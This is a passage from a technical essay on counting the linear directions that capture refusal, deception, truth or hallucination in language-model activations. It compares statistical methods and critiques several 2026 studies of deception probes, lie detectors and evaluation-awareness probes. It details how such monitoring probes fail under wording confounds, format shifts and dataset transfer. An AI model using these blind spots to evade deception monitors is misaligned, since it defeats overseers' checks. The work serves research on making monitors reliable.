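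Training on average error creates a similar problem. Sohoni and colleagues give an example in which each of two classes has a common and a rare subclass. As the rare subclasses' share of the data approaches zero, a linear model trained on average loss approaches 0% accuracy on its worst subclass, while a model trained to do well on its worst subclass approaches 100%. The second method needs subclass labels, which Sohoni and colleagues estimate by clustering a network's internal features. They created extra clusters and filtered out the spurious ones because standard clustering methods often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. Clustering activations to discover routes may miss rare routes in the same way.

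A rare subclass can be the most important one. Sohoni and colleagues cite a chest X-ray model that was substantially worse at recognising a collapsed lung in patients without a chest drain. Drains are the usual treatment, so the model did worst on the clinically important cases. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019) reports performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

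An estimate can be too low even when the data include every route. Huang and colleagues model the response as a random smooth function of *d* coordinates plus noise. With high probability, the weakest direction's signal in sliced inverse regression shrinks at least exponentially as *d* grows, so the number of cases needed to recover the whole central subspace typically grows exponentially. Their proof assumes a numerical response and normally distributed inputs, so it is only suggestive for refusal labels.

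### Sampling from one prompt family

A random sample of 50 refusals misses the 2% route 36% of the time, and a larger sample reduces the risk. Using a single prompt family is worse, because if the family triggers only one route, even 50,000 prompts will cover only that route. Held-out prompts from the same family can't reveal the problem because they leave out the same routes.

In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) measured how much a direction depends on wording. Each direction was the difference in mean activations between prompts that announce an evaluation and prompts that read like ordinary use. He put the same task text inside 36 combinations of wording and compared the resulting directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Directions built from the same wording but different tasks had a cosine of 0.9995, while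 those built from different wordings had a cosine of only 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. One task was enough to recover a wording's direction almost exactly, so adding tasks could hardly change it.

This doesn't hold for every dataset. When Noël repeated the one-item test on another study's prompts, which varied more in surface form, the cosine was only 0.14. Different directions also don't prove that the model takes different routes, since the wording itself can move the activation. However, researchers can't distinguish these explanations if they use only one wording.

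Deception probes show a similar dependence on prompts. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes, varying the system prompts (the standing instructions given to a model), factual statements, layers and token selections. The choice of system prompts explained 70.6% of the variance in performance, compared with 2.5% for the set of factual statements. So adding statements under the same pair of prompts would probably do little to help a probe generalize.

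### Errors that raise the count

The inequality holds for exact counts, but a study has only an estimate, which may be too high. An estimate from some of the routes is therefore not automatically a lower bound on the count for all of them.

One cause is a confound between prompt family and outcome. Suppose refusal moves the activation by (2, 0, 0) in two prompt families. The refused prompts in the first family are also multiple-choice questions, which adds (0, 3, 0), and those in the second are unusually long, which adds (0, 0, 3). The measured differences are then (2, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 3). These are linearly independent, so their span has dimension 2, although refusal itself accounts for only one direction.

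*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) shows that a probe's output can depend strongly on format. Devbunova trained a probe to distinguish benchmark questions from ordinary chat messages, a common way to look for signs that a model recognises an evaluation. The probe classified 94.5% of chat messages rewritten in a benchmark format as evaluations. After training on both formats in both classes, it misclassified only 7.2%.

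A confound shared by all the families can lower the count, because one irrelevant coordinate may separate all the outcomes. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested lie-detection probes on a model playing characters such as a flat-earther. At first, every false answer followed a character prompt and every true answer followed the default prompt, so the prompt alone revealed the label. When both kinds of answer followed the same character prompt, the AUROCs of two probes fell from 0.862 and 0.901 to 0.438 and 0.328, while two other probes hardly changed. The system prompt may not fully explain the drops, since the new arrangement also made the true answers less likely and put them at odds with the model's instructions.

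Pooling data from different groups can add a coordinate that identifies the group. Chiaromonte and colleagues analysed lean body mass in 202 athletes, using five measurements such as height and weight. With sliced inverse regression, they found one relevant coordinate for men, nearly the same one for women, and two when they pooled the sexes. They suggest that the extra coordinate may come from the difference between men and women. If prompt families have different refusal rates, a coordinate that identifies the family likewise helps predict refusal. That coordinate is useful to a monitor if the rates reflect real use, but not if they result from how the researcher assembled the dataset.

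Noise can make one direction look like several. Suppose the true difference between outcomes is the same vector of length 2 on two routes. Each activation has 4,000 entries with independent noise of standard deviation 1, and the researcher estimates the mean activation for each outcome on each route from 32 cases. The noise in each estimated difference then has a length of about 16, so the two estimates have a cosine of about 0.02 and look like separate directions. Real noise can be much milder, as the agreement between Noël's same-wording directions shows. But any noise makes an exact count of independent vectors useless, because the count will nearly always equal the number of routes.

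Estimators of the central subspace have the same difficulty. They measure the signal along each direction by an eigenvalue, which should be zero for an irrelevant direction. Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, point out that a finite sample never gives exactly zero, so noise can be hard to tell from a weak but real direction. They suggest that resampling or cross-validation might help.

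Small samples also produce directions that separate the outcomes by chance, and trying many settings makes it more likely that one of them will look good. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) reports results for probes trained on shuffled labels. Their average AUROC across layers was 0.488, but the best layer in one case reached 0.622. Choosing the best of many coordinate counts carries the same risk. Testing on held-out data with a larger sample reduces this risk. In *To See or To Please* (2026), probes fitted to 1,000 activations with random labels did not exceed 53% balanced accuracy at any layer of three models.

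Random labels can't reveal a confound, because shuffling also breaks the link between outcome and format. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to look for benchmark questions in a model's training data, therefore adds a second control, comparing the probe with the strongest classifier that researchers can build from surface differences between the two sets of prompts.

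## Tests on systems whose answer is known

An estimate of how many coordinates refusal needs can be too low or too high, and nobody has an independent count to compare it with. Statisticians can test an estimator on artificial data because they set the true number in the formula that generates the data. Chemists can restart a simulated molecule many times from one arrangement of its atoms and check whether their chosen coordinates predict where it ends up. Both kinds of test have found counts that were too low.

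### Sliced inverse regression

Sliced inverse regression (SIR) estimates the central subspace, the smallest subspace that keeps all the activation's information about the outcome. It works backwards from the outcome, by measuring how the average activation differs between outcomes. Ghojogh and colleagues describe a procedure with four steps:

1. Standardise the activations by subtracting the overall mean and rescaling, so that every direction has a variance of 1 and different directions are uncorrelated.
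2. Group the cases by outcome. A numerical outcome needs cutting into ranges, or slices, but class labels already supply the groups.
3. Average the standardised activations within each group.
4. Find the principal components of these averages, weighting each average by its group's share of the cases. The components with the largest eigenvalues, converted back to the original scale, are the estimated directions.

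With two outcomes, SIR can return at most one direction, and it may return none. In the earlier case with A at (0, 0) and B at (2, 0) and (−2, 0) on two equally common routes, the outcomes have the same average, so SIR finds no direction. *Test function* calls this the SIR pathology and shows that no method based on each outcome's average can find a coordinate if the outcome depends on it in the same way on both sides of zero and the coordinate's values are also symmetric around zero. Transforming the outcome first doesn't help. Unequal routes break the symmetry. If 60% of the B cases are at (2, 0), B averages (0.4, 0) and SIR finds the right axis, though the signal is weak.

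### Sliced average variance estimation

Sliced average variance estimation (SAVE) recovers the missing axis by comparing how widely the activations spread within each outcome. After the same standardisation, the data as a whole have a variance of 1 in every direction, so their covariance matrix is the identity. The researcher subtracts each outcome's covariance matrix from the identity, squares the result and averages over the outcomes. The eigenvectors of this average are the estimated directions.

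In the example with opposite routes, suppose half the cases are A and every coordinate has noise with standard deviation 1. Along the first axis, the variance is 1 for A, 5 for B and 3 overall. Standardising divides these variances by 3, which leaves 1/3 for A and 5/3 for B. They differ from 1 by −2/3 and +2/3, which would average to 0, but SAVE squares the differences before averaging, so the eigenvalue is 4/9, or about 0.44. Along the second axis, both outcomes have a variance of 1, so the eigenvalue is 0 and SAVE returns only the first axis.

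The eigenvalues below are from applying each method to the three cases in the earlier table, assuming this noise, equally common outcomes and routes, and unlimited data.

| Outcome A | Outcome B | Dimension of the central subspace | SIR eigenvalues | SAVE eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 2) | 2 | 0.33 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.11 |
| (0, 0) | (2, 0) and (−2, 0) | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.44 and 0 |
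| (0, 0) and (2, 10) | (2, 0) and (4, 10) | 2 | 0.49 and 0 | 0.24 and 0 |

SIR undercounts by one coordinate in every test. SAVE undercounts by one only when long prompts shift both outcomes by (2, 10). In that case, the B points are the A points moved by (2, 0), so both outcomes have the same covariance and SAVE can use only the difference between their means. It returns a direction close to (1, −0.2), which a good linear probe also uses, so a monitor would lose almost nothing from this undercount.

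Glaws and colleagues ran both methods on functions of ten normally distributed inputs. The first function squared a single weighted sum of the inputs, so it needed one coordinate. Every SIR eigenvalue was close to zero, but SAVE produced one eigenvalue far above the rest, and plotting the output against the recovered coordinate showed the expected parabola. The second function needed three coordinates, and both methods showed a clear gap after the third eigenvalue.

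Glaws and colleagues also constructed a bullseye example on which both methods fail. It has two normally distributed inputs, and the outcome is B when the point lies in a ring around the origin and A otherwise. For suitable radii, such as 1 and about 1.87, the inputs have the same mean and covariance under both outcomes. Both methods then return no directions, although predicting the outcome takes two coordinates. Glaws and colleagues concede that such cases may be rare in practice, but point out that nobody can say how rare without first describing a typical problem.

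The amount of data needed is a more pressing difficulty for activations. SAVE does worse than SIR on small samples because covariances are harder to estimate than means. For an activation with 4,000 entries, the mean has 4,000 numbers and the covariance matrix has about 8 million distinct ones. According to an earlier result cited by Huang and colleagues, even SIR converges on the right subspace only if the number of cases grows faster than the number of entries. With fewer cases than entries, the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so the standardising step is impossible.

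A researcher with a few hundred prompts would therefore have to reduce the activations to fewer dimensions first, perhaps to their leading principal components, which might discard the direction that matters. Sparse versions of SIR avoid this by assuming that only a small share of the inputs affects the outcome. That assumption seems doubtful for language models, where a useful direction may be spread over thousands of entries.

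Both methods also make assumptions about the shape of the data. SIR needs a linearity condition, which holds if the activations form an elliptical cloud. SAVE needs this and a condition on variances, and *Test function* notes that the two together come close to requiring a normal distribution. Ghojogh and colleagues consider linearity a fairly minor concern, since low-dimensional projections of high-dimensional data tend to look normal. But activations from a few prompt families may well form separate clumps. Glaws and colleagues found that when inputs were spread evenly over a box, irrelevant directions could get eigenvalues above zero, which would raise the estimated number of coordinates.

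### Choosing the number of directions

Eigenvalues estimated from data are never exactly zero, so the researcher has to decide how many to count. One approach is a sequence of significance tests based on the average of the smallest eigenvalues. The researcher first tests whether all the eigenvalues could be zero apart from sampling noise. If the test rejects this, the researcher sets the largest eigenvalue aside and tests the rest, repeating this until a test no longer rejects. The estimate is the number of eigenvalues set aside. With few cases, the tests have little power, so the sequence tends to stop early and give too low an estimate.

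The bootstrap measures the noise more directly. The researcher resamples the original cases with replacement many times, keeping the dataset the same size, and recomputes the eigenvalues each time to see how much they vary. Glaws and colleagues did this for a simplified model of plasma flowing between two plates. The model has five inputs, and its output depends on two combinations of their logarithms. The SIR eigenvalues dropped sharply after both the first and the second, but the largest drop came after the first, and the estimated subspace was also most accurate with one dimension. Anyone who stopped at the largest gap would have reported one coordinate instead of two. The second coordinate added only a slight curvature to the relationship, so leaving it out would have caused only a small error in prediction.

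The size of the gap matters because the error in an estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap after the subspace's last direction. Glaws and colleagues prove this and show that the error also falls with the square root of the number of cases in the smallest slice. In a refusal study, the rarer outcome therefore limits the precision, so collecting 10,000 compliances won't make up for having only 50 refusals.

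No procedure of this kind can find a direction that affects the output only outside the sampled region. Glaws and colleagues give the example of an output that is the square of one weighted sum when every input is positive, and the square of a different weighted sum otherwise. The central subspace has one dimension if only positive inputs are sampled, and two if all inputs are. One dimension is the correct answer for the restricted sample, so no significance test will reject it.

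### Failure beyond four dimensions

SIR and related methods tend to miss part of a central subspace that has more than about four dimensions. This was a puzzle for decades, because theorems guaranteed that SIR would find a subspace of any fixed dimension, given enough data. Most published experiments stopped at four dimensions.

Huang and colleagues' explanation starts from the exponential loss of signal described in the previous section. The smallest relevant SIR eigenvalue, λ, typically shrinks at least as fast as e^(−θ*d*), where *d* is the dimension of the central subspace and θ is a positive constant. They prove that when λ is small enough, no method can guarantee an error much below *dp*/(*n*λ) across all the distributions they consider, where *p* is the number of inputs and *n* the number of cases. Together, these results mean that *n* has to grow at least in proportion to e^(θ*d*)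 × *dp*.

The value of θ depends on the problem, but if it were 1, going from four dimensions to eight would require about 109 times as many cases. The proof also assumes that the researcher knows *d* in advance, and the problem is harder without that knowledge. So if one of these methods returns three or four directions for a graded measure of refusal, that is only weak evidence against the true number being eight.

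### The committor test

Chemists can check a set of coordinates without estimating a subspace. They collect many configurations that share the same values of the proposed coordinates, then use repeated simulations to estimate each configuration's committor, the probability that the system reaches B before A from that configuration. If the coordinates capture everything that affects the committor, all the configurations have about the same committor, and a histogram of the estimates has one narrow peak. A broad or two-peaked histogram means that a coordinate is missing.

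An average can't replace the histogram, because an average committor of 0.5 could mean that every configuration has an even chance of reaching B, or that half are certain to reach it and half are certain not to.

Liang, Díaz Leines and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of a Multi-Dimensional Reaction Coordinate for Crystal Nucleation in Ni3Al*, applied the test to a molten nickel–aluminium alloy as it began to solidify. They simulated 6,912 atoms at 20% below the melting temperature and considered 22 candidate coordinates. They defined the system as liquid when its largest solid cluster had at most 15 atoms, and as solid when that cluster had at least 500. For each histogram they used at least 50 configurations and ran 100 simulations from each configuration. With 100 runs, an estimated committor of 0.5 has a standard error of 0.05, so the histogram's peak would have some width even with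 a perfect set of coordinates.

Cluster size was the obvious first choice of coordinate, because it describes solidification well in many simpler systems. The histograms did not support this choice, although the average committor rose steadily with size and passed 0.5 at 427 atoms.

| Coordinates held fixed | Configurations | Committor values |
|---|---|---|
| Size (427 atoms) | 100 | Spread over the whole range |
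| Size (about 320 atoms) and high crystallinity | 214 | Spread over the whole range, with slightly more near 0 and 1 |
| The same size and crystallinity, with high chemical order | 55 | Sharp peak near 1 |
| The same size and crystallinity, with low chemical order | 54 | Sharp peak near 0 |

Crystallinity measures how regularly the atoms are arranged. Chemical order measures how closely the pattern of nickel and aluminium atoms matches the pattern in the most stable crystal. Clusters of the same size and crystallinity grew or dissolved depending on their chemical order.

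Liang and colleagues also found evidence of two routes. Among 1,087 configurations with 427-atom clusters, some clusters had built up a face-centred cubic crystal lattice and others a body-centred cubic one, while few contained much of both. Size alone could not distinguish the two kinds.

They conclude that the process needs all three coordinates. But the evidence for chemical order comes from small, highly crystalline clusters. In large, less crystalline clusters, mixed lattices made chemical order ambiguous, and it tracked the committor much less closely. The two sharp peaks also come from clusters at the extremes of chemical order, not the clusters in between. Three coordinates may therefore be enough on one route but too few on another. This is also not a count of linear coordinates, since cluster size is a complicated function of the atoms' positions.

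A coarser check, which needs no histogram, uses the average committor along the proposed coordinates. Zhao, Shen and Skeel (2009), in *Maximum Flux Transition Paths of Conformational Change*, require that it has no peaks or dips between A and B. Their example is an S-shaped path that runs from left to right but doubles back in the middle. If most of the real progress happens on the backward stretch, the average committor rises, falls and rises again along the horizontal axis, so another coordinate is needed. Passing this check isn't enough, because in the alloy the average committor rose steadily with cluster size even though size was a poor coordinate.

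These checks apply only to coordinates that someone has thought of. *Deep learning of committor and explainable artificial intelligence analysis* describes the histogram test as reliable but limited by its reliance on trial and error and physical intuition. Some chemists therefore start with a long list of candidates. In one study it reviews, of salt ions separating in water, the candidates were 71 ways of describing the water molecules that bridge the ions. The density of water between the ions and the number of bridging molecules were the most important.

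### Simulations with two pathways

In very simple systems, researchers can see every route on a map. In *From high-dimensional committers to reactive insights*, Strand, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) studied a particle moving at random on a two-dimensional energy landscape. Two deep wells represent A and B. The particle can cross directly between them over a single ridge or detour through a shallow third well. They divided the landscape into a 200 × 200 grid and calculated the committor at every point. They chose a temperature at which the particle used both routes to a meaningful extent.

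They then reversed the histogram test by fixing the committor and looking at how each coordinate varied. Both coordinates had distributions with two peaks, one for each pathway. Here the two peaks don't mean that a coordinate is missing, since the map has only two coordinates and the analysis includes both. Averaging a coordinate at each stage of the crossing would have hidden the two pathways, because the average could fall between them, where the particle seldom goes.

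*Following the Committor Flow* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tests a method for discovering routes on a similar landscape. The method starts from a guessed path, samples around it and trains a neural network to estimate the committor. It then takes the points where the estimate is close to 0.5 and follows the committor downhill to A and uphill to B. It clusters the resulting paths to find new places to sample, and repeats the cycle until the sampling converges. The method found both pathways from a single straight-line guess.

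Tests on small molecules show that other methods can miss pathways. On alanine dipeptide, a standard test molecule, Chen and colleagues recovered all the pathways already known to matter, whereas similar methods had found only one. On trialanine, a slightly larger molecule, they found 21 pathways, including all but the slowest of the five reported in an earlier study. They described all 21 with the same three angles, so a system can have many more pathways than coordinates needed to describe them.

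### Applying the tests to language models

A researcher can restart a language model as easily as a simulated molecule. To run the histogram test on a linear probe, they would collect prompts for which the probe predicts about a 50% chance of refusal, sample perhaps 100 replies to each, and plot a histogram of each prompt's refusal rate. If the rates cluster around 50%, the probe's coordinate is probably enough at that score. If the model always refuses half the prompts and never refuses the others, something the coordinate doesn't capture decides the outcome. The probe would pass a calibration check in both cases, because that check compares predicted refusal rates with average observed ones.

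The test needs a manageable 10,000 replies, 100 for each of 100 prompts. With only 10 replies per prompt, the standard error of each share would rise to about 0.16, and the noise alone could make the histogram look broad. If the model always picks its most probable next token, every share is 0 or 1, so any coordinate value that produces both outcomes gives two peaks.

A broad histogram is harder to interpret for a language model than for a molecule. A molecule's starting state consists entirely of its atoms' positions, apart from velocities that the chemist randomises. An activation at one layer and token position is only part of a language model's state, because attention lets later tokens use information from every earlier position. Two prompts could have identical activations at the chosen position and still lead to different refusal rates. The missing coordinate might therefore be somewhere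 else in the model, in which case adding directions at the same position would not find it.

Language models also have no fixed energy landscape. In the alloy, energy and temperature determine how often each kind of 427-atom cluster occurs, so the histogram describes the alloy itself. The researcher chooses how often each kind of prompt occurs in the test set, so doubling the number of fiction prompts could change the histogram without any change in the model.

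The most serious difference is that nobody can list a language model's routes or view them on a map. In the earlier toy case, ordinary requests were at (0, 0), harmful ones at (4, 0) and blanket instructions to refuse at (0, 4). If a researcher used only ordinary requests to test at a first entry of 0, the refusal rates would form a single narrow peak close to 0, and the first entry would appear to be enough. A second peak, close to 1, would appear only if the researcher included prompts with the blanket instruction.

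## Probe accuracy as coordinates are added

Researchers can also estimate the number of coordinates by giving a probe more and more of them until its accuracy stops improving. This procedure, a rank sweep, needs only labelled activations and ordinary probes. It has four steps:

1. Put the coordinates in order, using the training set alone.
2. Keep the first *k* coordinates and fit a new probe to them.
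3. Score that probe on held-out data, then repeat with a larger *k*.
4. Plot the scores against *k* and apply a stopping rule, such as taking the *k* with the highest score or the smallest *k* that passes a threshold.

Authors often report the resulting number of coordinates as the dimension of deception or of truth. But the order in which coordinates are added, the stopping rule and the number of labels can each change that number, sometimes tenfold.

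### The order of the coordinates

Principal components are ordered by variance, regardless of the outcome, whereas partial least squares (PLS) uses the outcome labels. The first PLS component is the direction along which activations covary most with the outcome, and each later component is the equivalent direction in what remains after removing the earlier ones. With two outcomes, the first PLS component is the difference between the class means.

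In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tried both orders on probes that detect hallucinations (false or unsupported statements), using three datasets and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Five PLS components gave a mean AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.929 for the first 100 components in order of variance.

A greedy search repeatedly adds whichever remaining coordinate raises the validation score most, so it can overcount how many are needed. Suppose the outcome is *s* = 1 or −1, and there are three candidate coordinates: *s* plus a large noise *n*, *n* alone, and *s* plus a small separate noise. The third is the best on its own, so the search takes it first. It must then add both of the others to remove the noise completely, for a total of three coordinates. The first two would have been enough, because subtracting *n* from *s* + *n* leaves *s*.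 That difference is itself a direction, so a researcher who could read along any direction would need only one coordinate. The search also compares many candidates at every step, and some will look useful by chance.

A probe that predicts several outcomes has a weight vector for each, so coordinates can also be ordered by a singular value decomposition (SVD) of these vectors. The SVD finds the direction that accounts for the largest share of the weights, then the one that accounts for the largest share of the remainder, and so on.

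Refitting the probe at each *k* also matters. Training fits all the weights jointly, so a probe that loses some coordinates without being refitted may do worse than a new probe trained on the remaining ones.

### Deception in Gemma 3

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* reports a sweep over PCs in four sizes of Gemma 3, a family of Google models, from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters. The study uses three datasets, each with 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples:

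- D-RepE contains factual questions, with a system prompt that asks for either an honest answer or a deliberately false one.
- D-Role contains role-play scenarios in which a character has to deceive.
- D-MASK contains cases in which the model's stated answer contradicts an estimate of what it believes.

Each probe used the layer that worked best for its model, excluding the first 30% of layers, where a probe might detect only the system prompt. The table below shows the AUROCs from the published sweep, which covers D-RepE, alongside a toy case explained after the table.

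| Model | 1 PC | 3 PCs | 5 PCs | 10 PCs | 20 PCs | 50 PCs | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.609 | 0.816 | 0.908 | 0.977 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| 4B | 0.661 | 0.963 | 0.981 | 0.994 | 0.997 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| 12B | 0.804 | 0.845 | 0.938 | 0.984 | 0.984 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| 27B | 0.672 | 0.819 | 0.990 | 0.997 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Toy case | 0.760 | 0.890 | 0.943 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.987 |

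The study is wrong to conclude that these results decisively reject a single direction for deception. Its formula for the single-direction hypothesis describes a logistic probe. The logistic probe on the full activation uses one direction and ranks the test cases almost perfectly in all four models. The low scores in the first column show only that this direction is not the first PC.

The toy case shows how a single direction can produce such a curve. Suppose an activation has ten useful entries, each of which varies far more than the next, so that the entries are almost exactly the PCs. On every entry, the means of the two outcomes are one standard deviation apart, and the noise is Gaussian and independent. The best probe on the first *k* entries divides each by its standard deviation and adds the results. The gap between the outcome means grows in proportion to *k* and the noise in proportion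 to √*k*, so the AUROC is Φ(√(*k*/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. At 1, 3, 5 and 10 PCs, this curve stays within the range of the four Gemma models, even though all the activation's information about the outcome lies along one direction, the scaled sum of the ten entries.

Real activations could have more structure than this, but in D-RepE it can make little difference. A small neural network given the whole activation scores between 0.998 and 1.000, about the same as the linear probe. The curve measures how many leading PCs a good direction uses, which could help someone who has to compress activations before storing them, but it doesn't measure how many coordinates are needed to separate the outcomes.

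A separate problem is that the labels record the instruction, not the outcome. In 29% to 41% of the D-RepE examples labelled deceptive, depending on the model, the answer still contained the truth. The probe did just as well on these failed lies as on successful ones. At 4B, for example, it scored 0.999 on the failures and 0.998 on the successes. It may have detected an intention to deceive or merely the presence of a deceptive prompt. Either way, the sweep does not count the coordinates that separate true answers from false ones.

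### Transfer between the deception datasets

The study's better argument against a single direction is that its probes transfer poorly. Every probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on the dataset its training examples came from, but scores were much lower on the other datasets.

| Trained on | Tested on | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-RepE | D-Role | 0.572 | 0.512 | 0.443 | 0.460 |
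| D-RepE | D-MASK | 0.217 | 0.215 | 0.753 | 0.147 |
| D-Role | D-RepE | 0.567 | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.774 |
| D-Role | D-MASK | 0.797 | 0.854 | 0.433 | 0.222 |
| D-MASK | D-RepE | 0.533 | 0.327 | 0.442 | 0.402 |
| D-MASK | D-Role | 0.503 | 0.488 | 0.520 | 0.502 |

None of the 24 scores reaches 0.90, the threshold the study set in advance for calling a direction universal. Eleven are below 0.5. The lowest, 0.147, would become 0.853 if the sign were reversed, so the D-RepE direction at 27B carries information about D-MASK.

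These scores show that a direction fitted to one dataset can't be trusted on another, but not that the three datasets together need more than one coordinate. In the earlier toy cases, a probe trained on one route could fail on the other even though a single direction covered both. The transfer experiment trains each probe on a single dataset, so it doesn't directly test whether one direction could cover all three. A direct test would train one linear probe on all three datasets and score it on each.

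A poor choice of layer could also have caused the failures, since each probe used the layer that was best for its own training data. But retraining the probes at the best layer for the test data didn't help. According to the study, the average score fell from 0.711 to 0.663 at 12B and from 0.602 to 0.574 at 27B. The starting averages are hard to reconcile with the table above, where the scores average 0.575 at 12B and 0.418 at 27B, so the exact effect of the layer is uncertain.

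In a further experiment, broader training data improved a probe that still used only one coordinate. The system prompts asked for answers in eight styles, such as those of a pirate or a sarcastic speaker. At 27B, the ordinary D-RepE probe had an average AUROC of 0.485 across the styles, no better than guessing. A probe whose training data included four of the styles averaged 0.983 on the other four. Part of the improvement came from a change of layer, since a probe without the extra training averaged 0.921 on the same four styles at the new layer.

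### A test that could hardly succeed

The study also looked for statistically significant components in the differences between paired activations. It ran PCA on the differences and compared the eigenvalues with those from 1,000 copies of the data with random sign flips. A component counted as significant if its eigenvalue exceeded the 95th percentile of those from the copies. The study found none in the pooled data from any of the four models, and none in any single dataset at 4B or 27B. It infers that the signal comes from many weak features that don't form a coherent subspace.

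That inference fails if the test flipped the signs of whole difference vectors, and the paper doesn't specify whether it did. PCA works from the products of every pair of entries in each difference, summed over all differences. Replacing a difference *d* with −*d* reverses both signs in each product, so the product stays the same. For example, (2, 1) and (−2, −1) both give the products 4, 2 and 1. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026) proves the general result for pairs of true and false statements. The flipped copies would therefore have the same eigenvalues as the real data, and no component could exceed their 95th percentile, however strong it was.

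Standard PCA makes this worse because it subtracts the mean first. Suppose the four differences are (2, 1), (2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). The shared shift of 2 is the signal, but subtracting the mean removes it, and the largest remaining variance is 1. Flipping the signs of the last two differences makes the mean zero, so subtracting it removes nothing and the largest variance is 4. A strong and consistent signal would therefore make the real eigenvalue smaller than the flipped one.

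The published numbers fit this explanation. For the first component, the ratio of the real eigenvalue to the 95th percentile of the flipped ones ranged from 0.798 to 1.000 at 4B and 27B. On D-RepE at 27B, the first component contained 90.2% of the variance, but the ratio was only 0.989. Flipping each entry separately would have broken up such a component and pushed the ratio well above 1, unless a single entry dominated it. The test probably couldn't have detected any component, however strong, so its count of zero is not evidence about the number of coordinates.

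Random flips can work with a statistic other than eigenvalues. Vicidomini also swaps the true and false labels within pairs, but compares held-out AUROCs. The swaps don't change the estimated direction, but they scramble which end of it means "true", so the scores fall towards chance. On 45 pairs of well-known facts, the correct labels gave an AUROC of 0.938, while the 95th percentile for scrambled labels was 0.664.

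### Correctness, truth and hallucination

Other studies from 2026 seem to disagree about how many dimensions such signals have. *The Confidence Manifold* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest count. They ran PLS sweeps on eleven models with 124 million to 14 billion parameters, testing how well probes could tell correct answers from incorrect ones on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. With one component, the AUROC ranged from 0.718 to 0.927 across models. It peaked at 0.758 to 0.951 with two to eight components, then fell. In GPT-2, it dropped from 0.758 with three components to 0.621 with 32.

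Cho and colleagues conclude that the signal has two to eight dimensions. They argue that if it were spread over many directions, adding more of them to the probe would at worst make no difference. But the probe has to fit every extra component using the same labels, so even a useful component can add more error than information. A probe on all of GPT-2's activation entries, with a penalty on large weights to limit overfitting, also did better than the peak, reaching 0.80.

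Their other main finding suggests that a single coordinate is enough. Inside the PLS subspace, assigning each answer to the nearer of two class means was sufficient. The points equally far from the two means form a flat boundary, so this rule uses only the coordinate perpendicular to it. More flexible classifiers, including nonlinear ones, came within 0.02 of a linear probe in the nine models tested. The extra PLS components seem to help by improving the direction rather than by adding separate facts for a classifier to distinguish.

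Vicidomini reports that one dimension is enough to separate true statements from false ones when the model knows the facts. The main experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, and pairs of sentences that differ in one content word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The coordinates come from a decomposition of the differences within pairs. The first is the dominant direction, and the second is the next direction.

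| Material | Pairs | First coordinate | First two coordinates | Full activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-known facts | 45 | 0.938 | 0.931 | 0.989 |
| CounterFact, with many obscure facts | 250 | 0.792 | 0.795 | 0.854 |
| CounterFact mixed with TruthfulQA | 250 | 0.638 | 0.651 | 0.841 |

A probe on the full activation uses a single direction, just as a probe on the first coordinate does. The gap in accuracy between them therefore measures how far the best direction lies from the dominant difference, which depends on angle and noise, not on the number of dimensions. Vicidomini instead interprets the growing gap as a growing number of dimensions, which would mean that truth takes up more dimensions when the model knows less or when the material is more varied.

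The link between the gap and factual knowledge is also weaker than claimed. Vicidomini repeated the comparison in 14 models and reports that, within each family, the gap shrinks as models complete more of the facts correctly. The published figures support this for the two Llama 3.2 models, but the gap grows slightly between the two Granite models, from 0.144 to 0.150, even though the second completed more of the facts correctly. In Gemma 2, the instruction-tuned version completed slightly fewer facts correctly than the base version, but its gap was 0.007, compared with 0.098 for the base version.

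Ending each sentence with a full stop can change the result. Vicidomini did this so that both sentences in a pair had the same last token. Without the full stop, the last token is the word that makes the sentence true or false, so the difference between the activations partly reflects which two words were used. Removing the full stop cut the average gap across six models from 0.094 to 0.016. An analyst who left it out would have concluded that truth was close to one-dimensional in all six.

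Negation is a clearer example of two routes. A direction fitted to affirmative statements had an AUROC of 0.981 on other affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, an almost complete reversal. A direction that combined the two kinds scored 0.954 on negated statements. The differences between true and false for the two kinds had a cosine of −0.415, so the span dimension is 2, even though one coordinate was enough to read the negated statements correctly.

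Lee and colleagues describe hallucination as mostly a shift in the mean. The difference of means alone gave an average AUROC of 0.834 across their nine combinations of model and dataset. Adding four more directions raised this to 0.891, and a regularised probe on the full activation reached 0.952. A version of linear discriminant analysis designed for high-dimensional data, which also uses a single direction, reached 0.920. This closed about 73% of the gap between the difference of means and the regularised probe, so the improvement doesn't imply that more coordinates are needed. A small neural network came within 0.002 of the regularised probe in all nine cases, so nonlinear rules added almost nothing.

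The four studies differ mainly in the first direction they tried.

| Outcomes | First coordinate | AUROC with that coordinate | AUROC with a linear probe on the full activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest or deceptive instruction | First PC | 0.61–0.80 | 0.998–1.000 |
| Correct or incorrect answer | Difference of means | 0.72–0.93 | 0.80–0.97 |
| True or false sentence, well-known facts | Dominant difference within pairs | 0.94 | 0.99 |
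| Factual or hallucinated response | Difference of means | 0.83 | 0.95 |

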